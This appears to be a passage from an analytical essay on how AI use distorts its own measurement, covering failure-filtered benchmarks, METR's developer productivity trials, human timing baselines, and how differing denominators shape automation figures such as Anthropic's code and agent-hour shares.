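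OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models had solved when it built its science benchmark, FrontierScience, and it expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models (*Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025). GPT-5.2 still came first on the 100 olympiad-style questions, with 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%. If the filter lowered GPT-5.2's score by a few points, its true lead is larger. A slightly bigger reduction would have put Gemini first.

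### How large is the penalty?

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) provides the best measurements of this bias. Suppose a benchmark keeps a task only if fewer than half of a four-model panel solve it. When exactly one of the other three models solves a task, model A's result decides whether the task stays. If A fails, the task stays and counts against A. If A succeeds, the benchmark drops the task and A gets no credit. A's result doesn't affect whether any other task is kept. Li proves from this that being on the panel can never raise a model's score compared with giving its place to an outside model, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers it used to select the tasks.

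Li then measured the loss with stored results, drawing panels at random. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models but only 0.39 when it had 96, because a single vote rarely decided anything in the larger panel. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the loss fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. With four models, the loss was roughly 8 to 10 points on both benchmarks. A workplace that uses one AI system resembles an even smaller panel.

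Li also checked whether the penalty carries over to answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats. When the vote used answers in one format and Li scored the same models' answers in the other, the penalty on an eight-model panel was 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 for the answers used in the vote. So roughly a third of the penalty reflects weaknesses that persist across formats. The rest could be luck, or trouble with one way of wording the task.

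Models from the same family as panel members lost less. Li compared eight-model panels that had four members from one model family with panels that had only one. The family's other models, which hadn't voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks that the concentrated panel kept, relative to similar models from other families. That gap is much smaller than the one for A's relative in the table, where a single model did all the filtering and I chose a large overlap.

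#### Did any rankings change?

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shows how filtering a benchmark's questions can change the way models rank. Its builders removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly, and four of those eight were Llama 2 models. Li compared 75 models on the MMLU questions that remained and on all of MMLU. The order differed for 261 of the 2,775 pairs of models, while random subsets of the same size differed from full MMLU on only 16 to 39 pairs.

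Most of those changes involved systems close to guessing on the remaining questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as random subsets would give. Li then added 79 systems derived from the panel's models and found 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance, and in all of them the system that fell behind was derived from Llama 2.

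This is consistent with a penalty for related models, but MMLU-Pro also removed questions in a later review, and Li can't separate the two effects. In coding, however, BigCodeBench-Hard also filters by model success but had no clearly established reversals, and the number of pairs that changed order was normal for a random subset of its size. Filtering by failure can therefore misrank models, but a moderately large and varied panel seems to leave most comparisons between capable models unchanged.

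### Why builders filter anyway

Failure filters save a lot of expert time. The one used for Humanity's Last Exam cut the number of submissions reviewers faced from more than 70,000 to 13,000. Many of those it removed were too easy to distinguish between the models of the time.

Hard questions also make a test more efficient. Bowman and Dahl, who object to filtering, still point out that telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as telling 80% from 81%. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) similarly notes that a question every model always gets right provides no information about changes between model versions. But a question every model always gets wrong is equally uninformative, and a failure filter keeps those questions.

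*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports results for all 150 of its coding tasks and for the hardest 100 and 50. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the open model Kimi K2.6 by 51.8% to 37% on the full set, 34.3% to 16% on the hardest 100, and 13.4% to 3.8% on the hardest 50. The lead in percentage points was widest on the hardest 100, since both scores were close to zero on the hardest 50. Reporting all three sets also lets readers see whether a ranking depends on the builder's choice of difficulty cutoff. A benchmark such as CursorBench, whose tasks have grown from one version to the next, could do the same by keeping an easier set alongside the new one.

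### From panels to workplaces

Workplaces rarely try every case on the same AI system, which weakens the comparison with deliberate filters. If the support desk sent a random half of its tickets straight to people, A would score about 45% on all the tickets people handle, instead of 0%. Cases that a team keeps from A for legal or security reasons also reduce the penalty, because A never tried them. A customer may also insist on a person after A answers correctly, and that ticket would count in A's favour.

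Using several models spreads the penalty, but the result depends on how people use them. Suppose the desk divides its tickets evenly between A and two unrelated models that are equally good. A fails all of its own leftovers but resolves 36% of the other models', so it scores 24% overall, while an equally good outside model scores 36%. If the desk instead passes each failed ticket to the next model until all three have tried it, the leftovers are tickets that every model failed, as with the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and all three again score 0% unless a repeat attempt happens to succeed.

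Humanity's Last Exam could at least list the models on its panel. Someone who collects pull requests from public projects usually can't tell which AI tools the developers tried first, or whether they tried any. If most of the developers used the same popular model, the benchmark would put that model and related ones at a disadvantage without readers knowing.

The advantage reverses when a benchmark comes from work that AI completed. On the 620 tickets that A resolved, A scores 100%, its close relative 94% and the equally good unrelated model 78%. Harvest, Meta's benchmark of mostly successful coding sessions, could similarly favour models that resemble the one behind the company's assistant.

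## What happens to experiments when people will not work without AI?

Randomising which tasks people do with AI should avoid the problems of work records, but volunteers still decide whether to take part and which tasks to bring. By late 2025, many programmers were reluctant to bring tasks they might have to do without AI. METR ran one experiment with programmers early that year and began another in August, as this reluctance grew. The second is the clearest measured case of AI use keeping tasks out of a study.

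### How the two experiments worked

In both experiments, experienced open-source developers did their ordinary work on their own projects. Each developer described the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

One participant in the first experiment, who maintains a large project that imitates a web browser, picked 19 tasks from a backlog and expected each to take two hours at most. Random assignment allowed AI for nine and prohibited it for the other ten.

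The first experiment ran from February to June 2025, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers thought AI was helping them, and overestimated its help by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR (2026). These results apply to the tools of early 2025, which are long out of date.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second experiment, which had 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

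| Experiment and group | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks went faster with AI. Both later intervals include zero, so neither group on its own shows a clear speed-up.

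The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it. But the early figure covers all 16 original developers, while the later one covers only the ten who came back, and those who liked AI most may have been the least willing to return. One of the original developers told METR they felt "torn" between helping with the research and wanting to use AI. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

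### The tasks that developers kept back

When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR doesn't report how many tasks they withheld, but it thinks this selection affected a minority of developers and a minority of tasks.

One developer admitted to being "heavily biased" in choosing issues, avoiding work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The developer explained, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

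Leaving out even a few tasks like that can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts the time for nine of them by 4% each, and cuts the tenth from 20 hours to two. METR's first study analysed the logarithms of completion times, which in effect averages the proportional changes and gives every task equal weight. By that measure, AI cuts completion time by 23% across the ten tasks, but by only 4% if the developer withholds the tenth. The difference is even larger in total hours. If each of the other nine tasks takes two hours without AI, using AI cuts the total for all ten by about half, from 38 hours to about 19.

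Random assignment can't correct this. It makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but a task that nobody submits never reaches the draw.

The first experiment had some of the same problem. One participant later wrote that they had not wanted to risk a "no AI" assignment on tasks that seemed especially important or daunting. They also submitted neat, well-defined tasks and left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe as a single task, even though AI might have helped more there. Choosing well-defined tasks resembles the way SWE-bench's filters favour small, isolated bugs, and is unrelated to refusing to work without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore also came from a selected set of tasks.

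#### Tasks left unfinished

Some developers in the second experiment were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted if they couldn't use AI. One finished none of the tasks they had to do without it. This is a separate problem because it undermines the comparison even among tasks that were randomized.

Suppose a developer is assigned four tasks to do without AI, which would take one, two, three and ten hours, and gives up on the longest. The average recorded time falls from four hours to two. If AI halves the time for a matching set of four tasks, they also average two hours, so AI would appear to save no time. METR's first study adjusted for how long developers had expected each task to take, and the same adjustment would remove part of this error in the second. The adjustment wouldn't help if people gave up on tasks that turned out to be harder than expected.

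### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its results probably understate how much AI helps these developers, because the experiment is missing people who expect a lot from AI and tasks on which the participants expected AI to save the most time. This is the same selection bias as in the support-desk example, but here it distorts an estimate of time saved instead of a benchmark score.

The argument depends on developers being able to tell roughly which tasks AI speeds up. Developers in the first experiment were wrong even about whether AI was helping them overall, which gives some reason to doubt that they can. But people can overestimate the time saved on every task and still know which tasks benefit most. In that case, the withheld tasks would still have larger time savings than the submitted ones.

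Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was, and leaving out time spent supervising the agent would make it look faster. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times they reported weren't always for equivalent work.

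#### The effect of lower pay

METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second. The lower pay could have changed which tasks people submitted even if their view of AI had stayed the same.

Suppose a developer who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere has a task that would take two hours with AI or 20 without. If random assignment rules out AI, the task takes 18 more hours. For those hours, an experiment that pays $150 an hour would give the developer $900 more than they could earn elsewhere, and one that pays $50 would give them $900 less. The developer might reasonably submit the task to the first experiment and withhold it from the second.

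The withheld task is still one on which AI saves a lot of time, so leaving it out biases the estimate downwards. The pay cut casts more doubt on the conclusion that more withholding shows developers had come to rely on AI more. It also makes the absence of some developers harder to interpret, because low pay may have put off busy, well-paid people whatever they thought of AI, and losing them could bias the result in either direction.

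Based on its interviews and surveys, METR attributes the increase in selection mainly to higher expectations of AI and says the lower pay probably contributed. METR paid everyone in the second experiment the same rate, so the experiment itself can't separate the two causes.

Higher pay may not be enough to get people to work without AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied so much, with some people offering more than their whole estimated pay.

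### How much could the missing tasks matter?

An independent analyst used METR's published data to examine how much the effect of AI varied between tasks and developers. The analyst estimated that AI made work 6% faster across the whole second experiment.

Before the draw, developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help more, which supports METR's view that AI would have saved more time on the withheld tasks. The support is modest because the analyst gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

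Another model let the effect vary by developer. It put the average speed-up at 7% and the largest for any one developer at 25%.

The analyst then tried a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half of the developers are missing and that the missing developers all gain as much from AI as the developer with the 25% speed-up. It also assumes that half of the tasks are missing, and adds the seven-point gap between the two kinds of task to the speed-up on the missing ones. The average across all developers and tasks is then a speed-up of about 20%.

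The analyst assumed that half the tasks are missing, which is probably too many, because the 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks. But the assumed speed-ups may be much too low. A task that goes from 20 hours to two is far outside the range of averages the analyst used, and a few such tasks could outweigh many ordinary ones. The analyst acknowledges that the calculation can't correct for tasks nobody observed. The 20% figure depends on one set of assumptions, so it isn't an upper limit.

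### Old tasks and new tasks

Even if every developer submitted every task, it would be unclear which tasks the experiment should cover, because AI changes the work that people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still divides the day evenly, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

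The tasks that filled a workday before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The tasks that fill a workday now would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different tasks, and the gap between them can be much wider when AI has a larger effect. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones.

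The developers in METR's study could normally use AI, but they chose their tasks knowing that they might not be allowed to this time. METR suspects that the resulting mix fell somewhere between the old tasks and the new ones. If so, its percentages don't quite measure the gain from AI on either.

The new mix can also include tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that they would never have considered spending a week on. The time saved looks very large, even though the dashboard may add little to the project.

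### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six alternatives when it announced it would change the design. The table includes weaknesses METR has named and others that follow from the designs.

| Design | How it could help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept the rules | Higher cost, and little room for long tasks |
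| Observational data, such as coding logs | Covers a large amount of ordinary work | People choose when to use AI, and nobody times the same work without it |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can include people who would refuse an experiment | People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them |
| Experiments with a fixed task | Participants can't withhold tasks | The task may differ from their usual work |
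| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need to persuade people to give up AI | Omits human help and favours work that is easy to grade |
| Randomising whole developers instead of tasks | Removes part of the incentive to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse to join, and small effects are harder to detect |

These designs replace one kind of selection with another. For example, randomising by developer means asking some developers to do all their work without AI, when a growing share already refused to do half of it without AI.

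#### What METR has published since

METR lists no further developer trial with a no-AI condition in *Notes*, its list of informal updates, which runs to mid-November 2026, or in *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its main research list, which runs to late August. METR has instead tried several of the other approaches.

Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. They reported a larger median gain in speed, 3 times. METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey also has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

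METR (2026) analysed coding-agent transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, shortly before it announced the change to the trial's design. An AI model estimated how long the same work would have taken without help. The estimates implied time savings by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because the transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent. By contrast, the trial probably understates the benefit, because it lost tasks on which people most wanted to use AI.

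Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that code has not become more verbose. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

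METR also examined AI's effect on research inside Anthropic, using internal performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

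The closest successor to the developer trials is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026. All participants had the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

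This design avoids both main selection problems. Participants don't have to work without AI, so they have less reason to refuse, and they don't choose the task. But it covers only one task, and it compares a new model with an old one rather than AI with no AI.

Researchers could repeat the pilot with each new model and multiply the speed-ups together. To get a speed-up over unassisted work, they would still need someone to do the task without AI for the first comparison. Multiplying would also work only if the tasks stayed the same, but a task that challenged people using Opus 4.6 might be trivial for people using a much later model.

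### Losing the human yardstick

The shortage of people willing to work without AI affects benchmarks as well as productivity experiments, because benchmark builders often rate a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it unaided. METR, for example, uses such times to measure the length of task a model can complete.

Human completion times were hard to collect even before many programmers relied on AI. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR timed people on an earlier set of software tasks. Testers could drop a task if they weren't making progress, most had to stop after about eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts. If a task takes most people 12 hours, that average includes only unusually fast people, so the task looks shorter than it is.

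In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much such problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised METR's estimates of the task length that models can handle by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the estimates would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger testers had worked on the harder tasks, because METR hadn't published the necessary data.

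Choosing testers becomes a bigger problem as people rely more on AI, because those who still agree to work without it may be people who dislike AI, need the money or have an employer that bans the tools. One participant in METR's first experiment worked at Google, where company policy barred most outside coding assistants, and so had little experience with AI agents. Someone like that may be well practised at programming by hand and finish tasks faster than most developers now would without AI, which would make the tasks look easier.

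People who normally use AI may instead have lost some of their skill, as Bainbridge warned, although METR's experiments didn't measure this. A developer in the second experiment said that doing too much work without AI was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Times from people who had lost skill would make the same tasks look harder. The two errors have opposite effects, but a benchmark builder has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

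Cost is another obstacle. At $150 an hour, a 20-hour task costs $3,000 for each unassisted attempt, and a 200-hour task costs $30,000. A builder needs several attempts at each task because people take such different amounts of time. METR expects experiments to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

Estimates are therefore replacing some measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on what models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some researchers have AI models make the estimates. Epoch AI, which also had no times from engineers working unaided, used METR's transcript method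 to study 7,524 pull requests in the public repository of OpenAI's Codex coding tool.

An AI model's estimate of how long a task would take people is easy to get, but researchers need measured human times to check it. If the model's estimates are consistently twice the real times, every task's difficulty rating is double what it should be, and an AI tool that makes work twice as fast seems to make it four times as fast. Times that researchers recorded before people came to depend on AI could reveal this error, but only for the kinds of task they timed.

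## How does the shift distort measures of automation progress?

People often cite benchmark scores and task times as evidence for a broader claim about how far AI has automated some kind of work. That claim can mean three different things: how much of the old work a model can do, how much of today's incoming work AI handles, or how much of the work people still do could be taken over by a new model.

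Take the support desk on the day it first tests model B, while model A is still handling tickets.

| Question | What measures it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the old work can AI do? | A frozen benchmark built from tickets that predate AI | 74.5% for B |
| How much of today's intake does AI handle? | A deployment log that also counts the tickets people handle | 62%, all by A |
| How much of the work left to people could AI take over? | A refreshed benchmark built from residual cases | 33% to 54% for B |

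All three percentages are correct. If the desk keeps A and passes the tickets A fails to resolve to B, the automated share becomes 62% plus 38% times B's success rate on those tickets. The total is 74.5% if B can resolve every ticket A resolves and some others, and about 83% if their successes are independent. In the first case, the same test could produce a headline that B fails two-thirds of support tickets and another that B raises automation from 62% to 74.5%.

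Real measures don't fit the table exactly. SWE-bench is closest to the first row, but its filters kept only one pull request in forty, so its scores cover small, well-tested bugs rather than the old work as a whole. SWE-rebench may include AI-written fixes, which puts it somewhere between the second and third rows. Researchers can't answer the second question from a log of conversations with an AI system unless someone also counts the cases that never reached the AI.

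There is also a gap between what AI can do and what people let it do. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, lists costs, missing data, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance among the reasons. Records of use can also differ from each other. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, studied about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for AI agents and shared on GitHub. Across occupations, the files matched estimates of AI's capabilities more closely than they matched records of chatbot use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people take the trouble to set up an agent only where it works reliably, whereas trying a chatbot requires almost no effort.

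### Why automating cases isn't the same as saving labour

Even a complete count of the cases AI handles wouldn't show how much labour it saves, because some cases take much longer than others. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives a formula relating the number of cases handled to the labour saved. The paper is about automating the legal, security and other reviews a company carries out before it buys or builds software, but the formula applies to any queue of cases.

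Let T be the time a case took a person before AI arrived. Let J be 1 if the case still goes to a person and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of J is the share of cases people retain. The share of labour they retain is the old handling time of those cases divided by the old handling time of all cases:

retained labour share = average of (T × J) ÷ average of T

The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. Replacing the top of the fraction accordingly, and dividing through by the average of T, gives:

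retained labour share = share of cases retained + (covariance of T and J ÷ average of T)

If routing does not depend on how long a case takes, the covariance is zero and people's share of the labour equals their share of the cases. If people keep the longer cases, their share of the labour is larger. The reverse can happen in a project such as LLVM, which reserves some simple issues for newcomers.

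In Canale's example, people retain 20% of cases, and those cases used to take twice the average time. With 100 cases averaging one hour each, the 20 retained cases account for 40 of the 100 hours. The covariance is 0.4 − (0.2 × 1) = 0.2 hours, so the formula also gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 40%. If each retained case then takes 50% longer than before, perhaps because it arrives after a failed AI attempt, as Alibaba's escalated chats did, the 20 cases take 60 hours. The company has automated 80% of its cases but saved 40% of its labour, less any time spent checking the AI's work.

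Canale calls the full version of the formula "an accounting identity, not an estimated effect of agents", and chose the numbers in the example to illustrate it, so neither shows an observed effect of AI. To calculate its own figure, a company would need handling times from before it brought in AI, matched to the cases it now leaves to people.

Case counts can also hide progress. Suppose an easy support ticket takes staff five minutes, a medium one 15 and a hard one an hour, and the tickets A resolves would have taken the usual time for their band. A resolves 62% of tickets but saves only 30% of the staff's time, because the hard tickets it leaves account for most of the hours. Replacing A with B, the version that resolves everything A did, raises the share of tickets resolved by 12.5 points and the share of time saved by 18 points, to 48%. Tracking only tickets would therefore overstate the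 effect of A and understate the improvement from B.

Checking and maintenance can then use up the labour that automation saves. Canale calculates four scenarios for a hypothetical organisation whose reviews take the equivalent of 140 full-time staff. In every scenario people keep the same cases, which make up about 23% of the workload-weighted total and about 47% of the labour. The organisation then needs between 43.5 and 169 full-time staff, depending on how long the retained cases now take, how closely people review the routine ones, and how much correction and maintenance the system needs. The same automation rate can therefore accompany anything from a 69% cut in labour to a 21% increase.

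Measured progress also depends on whether steps or finished jobs are counted. Canale also tested models on 300 synthetic projects, each with a series of reviews to pass. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 95% of the individual reviews but completed the whole series without a failure in only 77% of its runs. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the figures were 74% and 25%. With results like DeepSeek's, a log of automated steps could make a process look three-quarters automated when only a quarter of the jobs are completed without a mistake.

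### When AI creates new work

The calculations so far assume that the set of incoming tasks stays fixed. But AI makes some tasks worth doing for the first time, and it gives people new tasks, such as checking its output. Both kinds of task change the denominator of any automation rate. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Tasks AI does | Tasks people do | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team's 100 original tasks | 60 | 40 | 60% |
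| The team adds 100 cheap new tasks, and AI does 95 of them | 155 | 45 | 77.5% |
| People also take on 50 tasks of checking AI's work | 155 | 95 | 62% |

AI does the same 60 of the original 100 tasks in every row. Its share first rises steeply and then falls almost to its starting level, while the number of tasks done by people more than doubles.

There is some evidence on the size of this effect, although it is getting old. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, and said that 27% of this Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. On those figures, about 16 of every 100 units of work were new. Claude helped with 44 of the remaining 84, so it helped with 52% of the work people would have done anyway, not 60%. These figures are employees' impressions of their own work, and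 they cover help from AI, which is a looser standard than AI completing a task.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth in checking. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to see what the agents are doing and by monitoring long chains of automated steps. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and hardly anyone had such tasks three years ago.

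#### Fixed lists of tasks

Economists often measure automation against O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and their tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), for instance, drew more than 3,000 text-based tasks from it and collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI's work from people who do those jobs. A fixed list like this suits the first of the three questions, because a rising score means that AI can do more of the listed work, regardless of how companies have changed their routing.

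The drawback of a fixed task list is that it omits new work until somebody adds it. Lee and colleagues compared their agent instruction files with nearly 18,000 O*NET task statements, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. An agent built for a job that didn't exist before can only be scored on its similarity to older tasks. Before making the comparison, they removed files that described setting up an agent without naming a concrete occupational task. This is a sensible way to reduce clutter, but it could also remove some of the meta-work that Wilmers and colleagues observed. Lee and colleagues intend their index for comparing occupations, and the missing work affects those comparisons less than it would affect a claim about the total amount of work delegated to AI.

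Benchmark tasks don't follow the proportions of the list either. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto O*NET and found them concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management tasks made up 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of management work is digital. Averaging scores across these benchmarks would mostly measure progress in programming, the field where AI use has probably changed the work records most.

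### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's published figures for its own automation ranged from about a quarter to about nine-tenths in 2026, mostly because they used different denominators.

Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Each percentage is a share of the research and development Anthropic was doing that month, so it can change when the company changes what it works on.

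Claude's share of work could rise sharply without an enormous change in the mix of tasks. Suppose that Claude led one of every 100 units of work in February, and that by August Anthropic had added 34 units of new work, all led by Claude, without handing over any of the old. Claude's share would be 35 out of 134, or 26%. This is an extreme case, and Anthropic has almost certainly handed over a good deal of old work too. But it requires total work to grow by only a third, at a company whose contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. New supervision tasks would lower Claude's share. Anthropic could separate the handover of old work from the change in the mix of tasks by applying the rate at which Claude led each kind of task in August to February's mix.

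#### Code written by Claude

Claude's share of code is much higher. According to the website The State of AI, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% for September. The denominator is all the code the company adds, which has grown enormously.

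Given the eightfold growth in merged code, an 80% share for Claude doesn't on its own establish that AI had replaced any of the code people used to write. Suppose that an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, with Claude writing 80% of them. The engineer now writes 160 lines, more than before AI. The number of lines the engineer writes drops below its old level only once Claude's share passes 87.5%. Claude's actual share in May was somewhere above 80%, so engineers may well have been writing less than in this example.

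The extra code may also be less valuable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a blog post that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader of the blog objected more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure, since having AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh. The fraction is a poor measure of labour saved, but it is useful for deciding how much oversight a codebase needs, for example, because somebody has to oversee the new code too.

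Anthropic's account supports the distinction between how much code AI writes and how much it speeds up research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged production code, but that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before appears contradictory because it uses a different baseline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR compared the pace with that of a year earlier, when Anthropic was already using AI. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, not the amount of research done. Lorica reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.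 METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

#### Agent hours

Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, hours worked by interactive AI agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Agents therefore accounted for 86% of the combined hours, while the company's other measure put Claude in the lead on 26% of research and development that month. The two figures cover different parts of the company, but the main difference is that an hour of agent time isn't a unit of work, so the 86% doesn't measure AI's share of the work. One employee can run several agents at once, and some of their output goes unread. The ratio would double if everybody ran twice as many agents on the same problems and kept the best answer.

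#### Conversations and coding sessions

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has yet another denominator, the conversations and requests that users choose to send. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude answer questions about transcripts from November 2025, including how complex each task was, how much freedom the user gave the AI, and whether it succeeded. The resulting success rate covers only tasks that people brought to Claude, so it doesn't measure the share of anyone's total incoming work that Claude completed.

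A changing mix of tasks can hide progress here, as it can in Anthropic's chart of success against task length. Suppose that 80% of the tasks people bring are easy and 20% are hard, and that a model succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for an average of 80%. Its successor succeeds on 95% and 60%, so people trust it with more hard tasks, which now make up half of what they bring. The average falls to 77.5%. Popular tasks have a particularly large influence on the average. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in the conversations, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations.

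In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". It began sampling more often, added a classifier for what each conversation produced, and reported use through its programming interface separately from chat and Cowork conversations, which it grouped together. These changes improve the index but make the June numbers harder to compare with January's. If users move their long jobs from ordinary chats to an agent, the average chat gets simpler even though they are giving AI no less work.

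Measures based on coding sessions also depend on who uses the agent and which tasks they give it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and counted a session as successful if the user accomplished what they set out to do. If a programmer doesn't start a session because they expect the agent to fail, that task can't lower the success rate. The study also found that Claude does more work per instruction for users who know more about the subject. If many beginners start using the agent, the average work per instruction could fall even as the agent improves.

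One of Anthropic's experiments works more like a benchmark built from work records. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a score of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The score covers only hard decisions, so it is closest to the third question, about work still left to people. If Anthropic used the same moments both times, the rise reflects better models. If it chose new ones, the meaning of "difficult" could have shifted as Claude took over more of the routine decisions.

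### Measures that don't sample the workplace

Some measures of AI progress don't use work records. One is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use it to set limits on how fast they advance. Routing can't directly affect pretraining loss because measuring it involves no support tickets or pull requests. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. So although pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, it can't be used to answer any of the three questions about automation.

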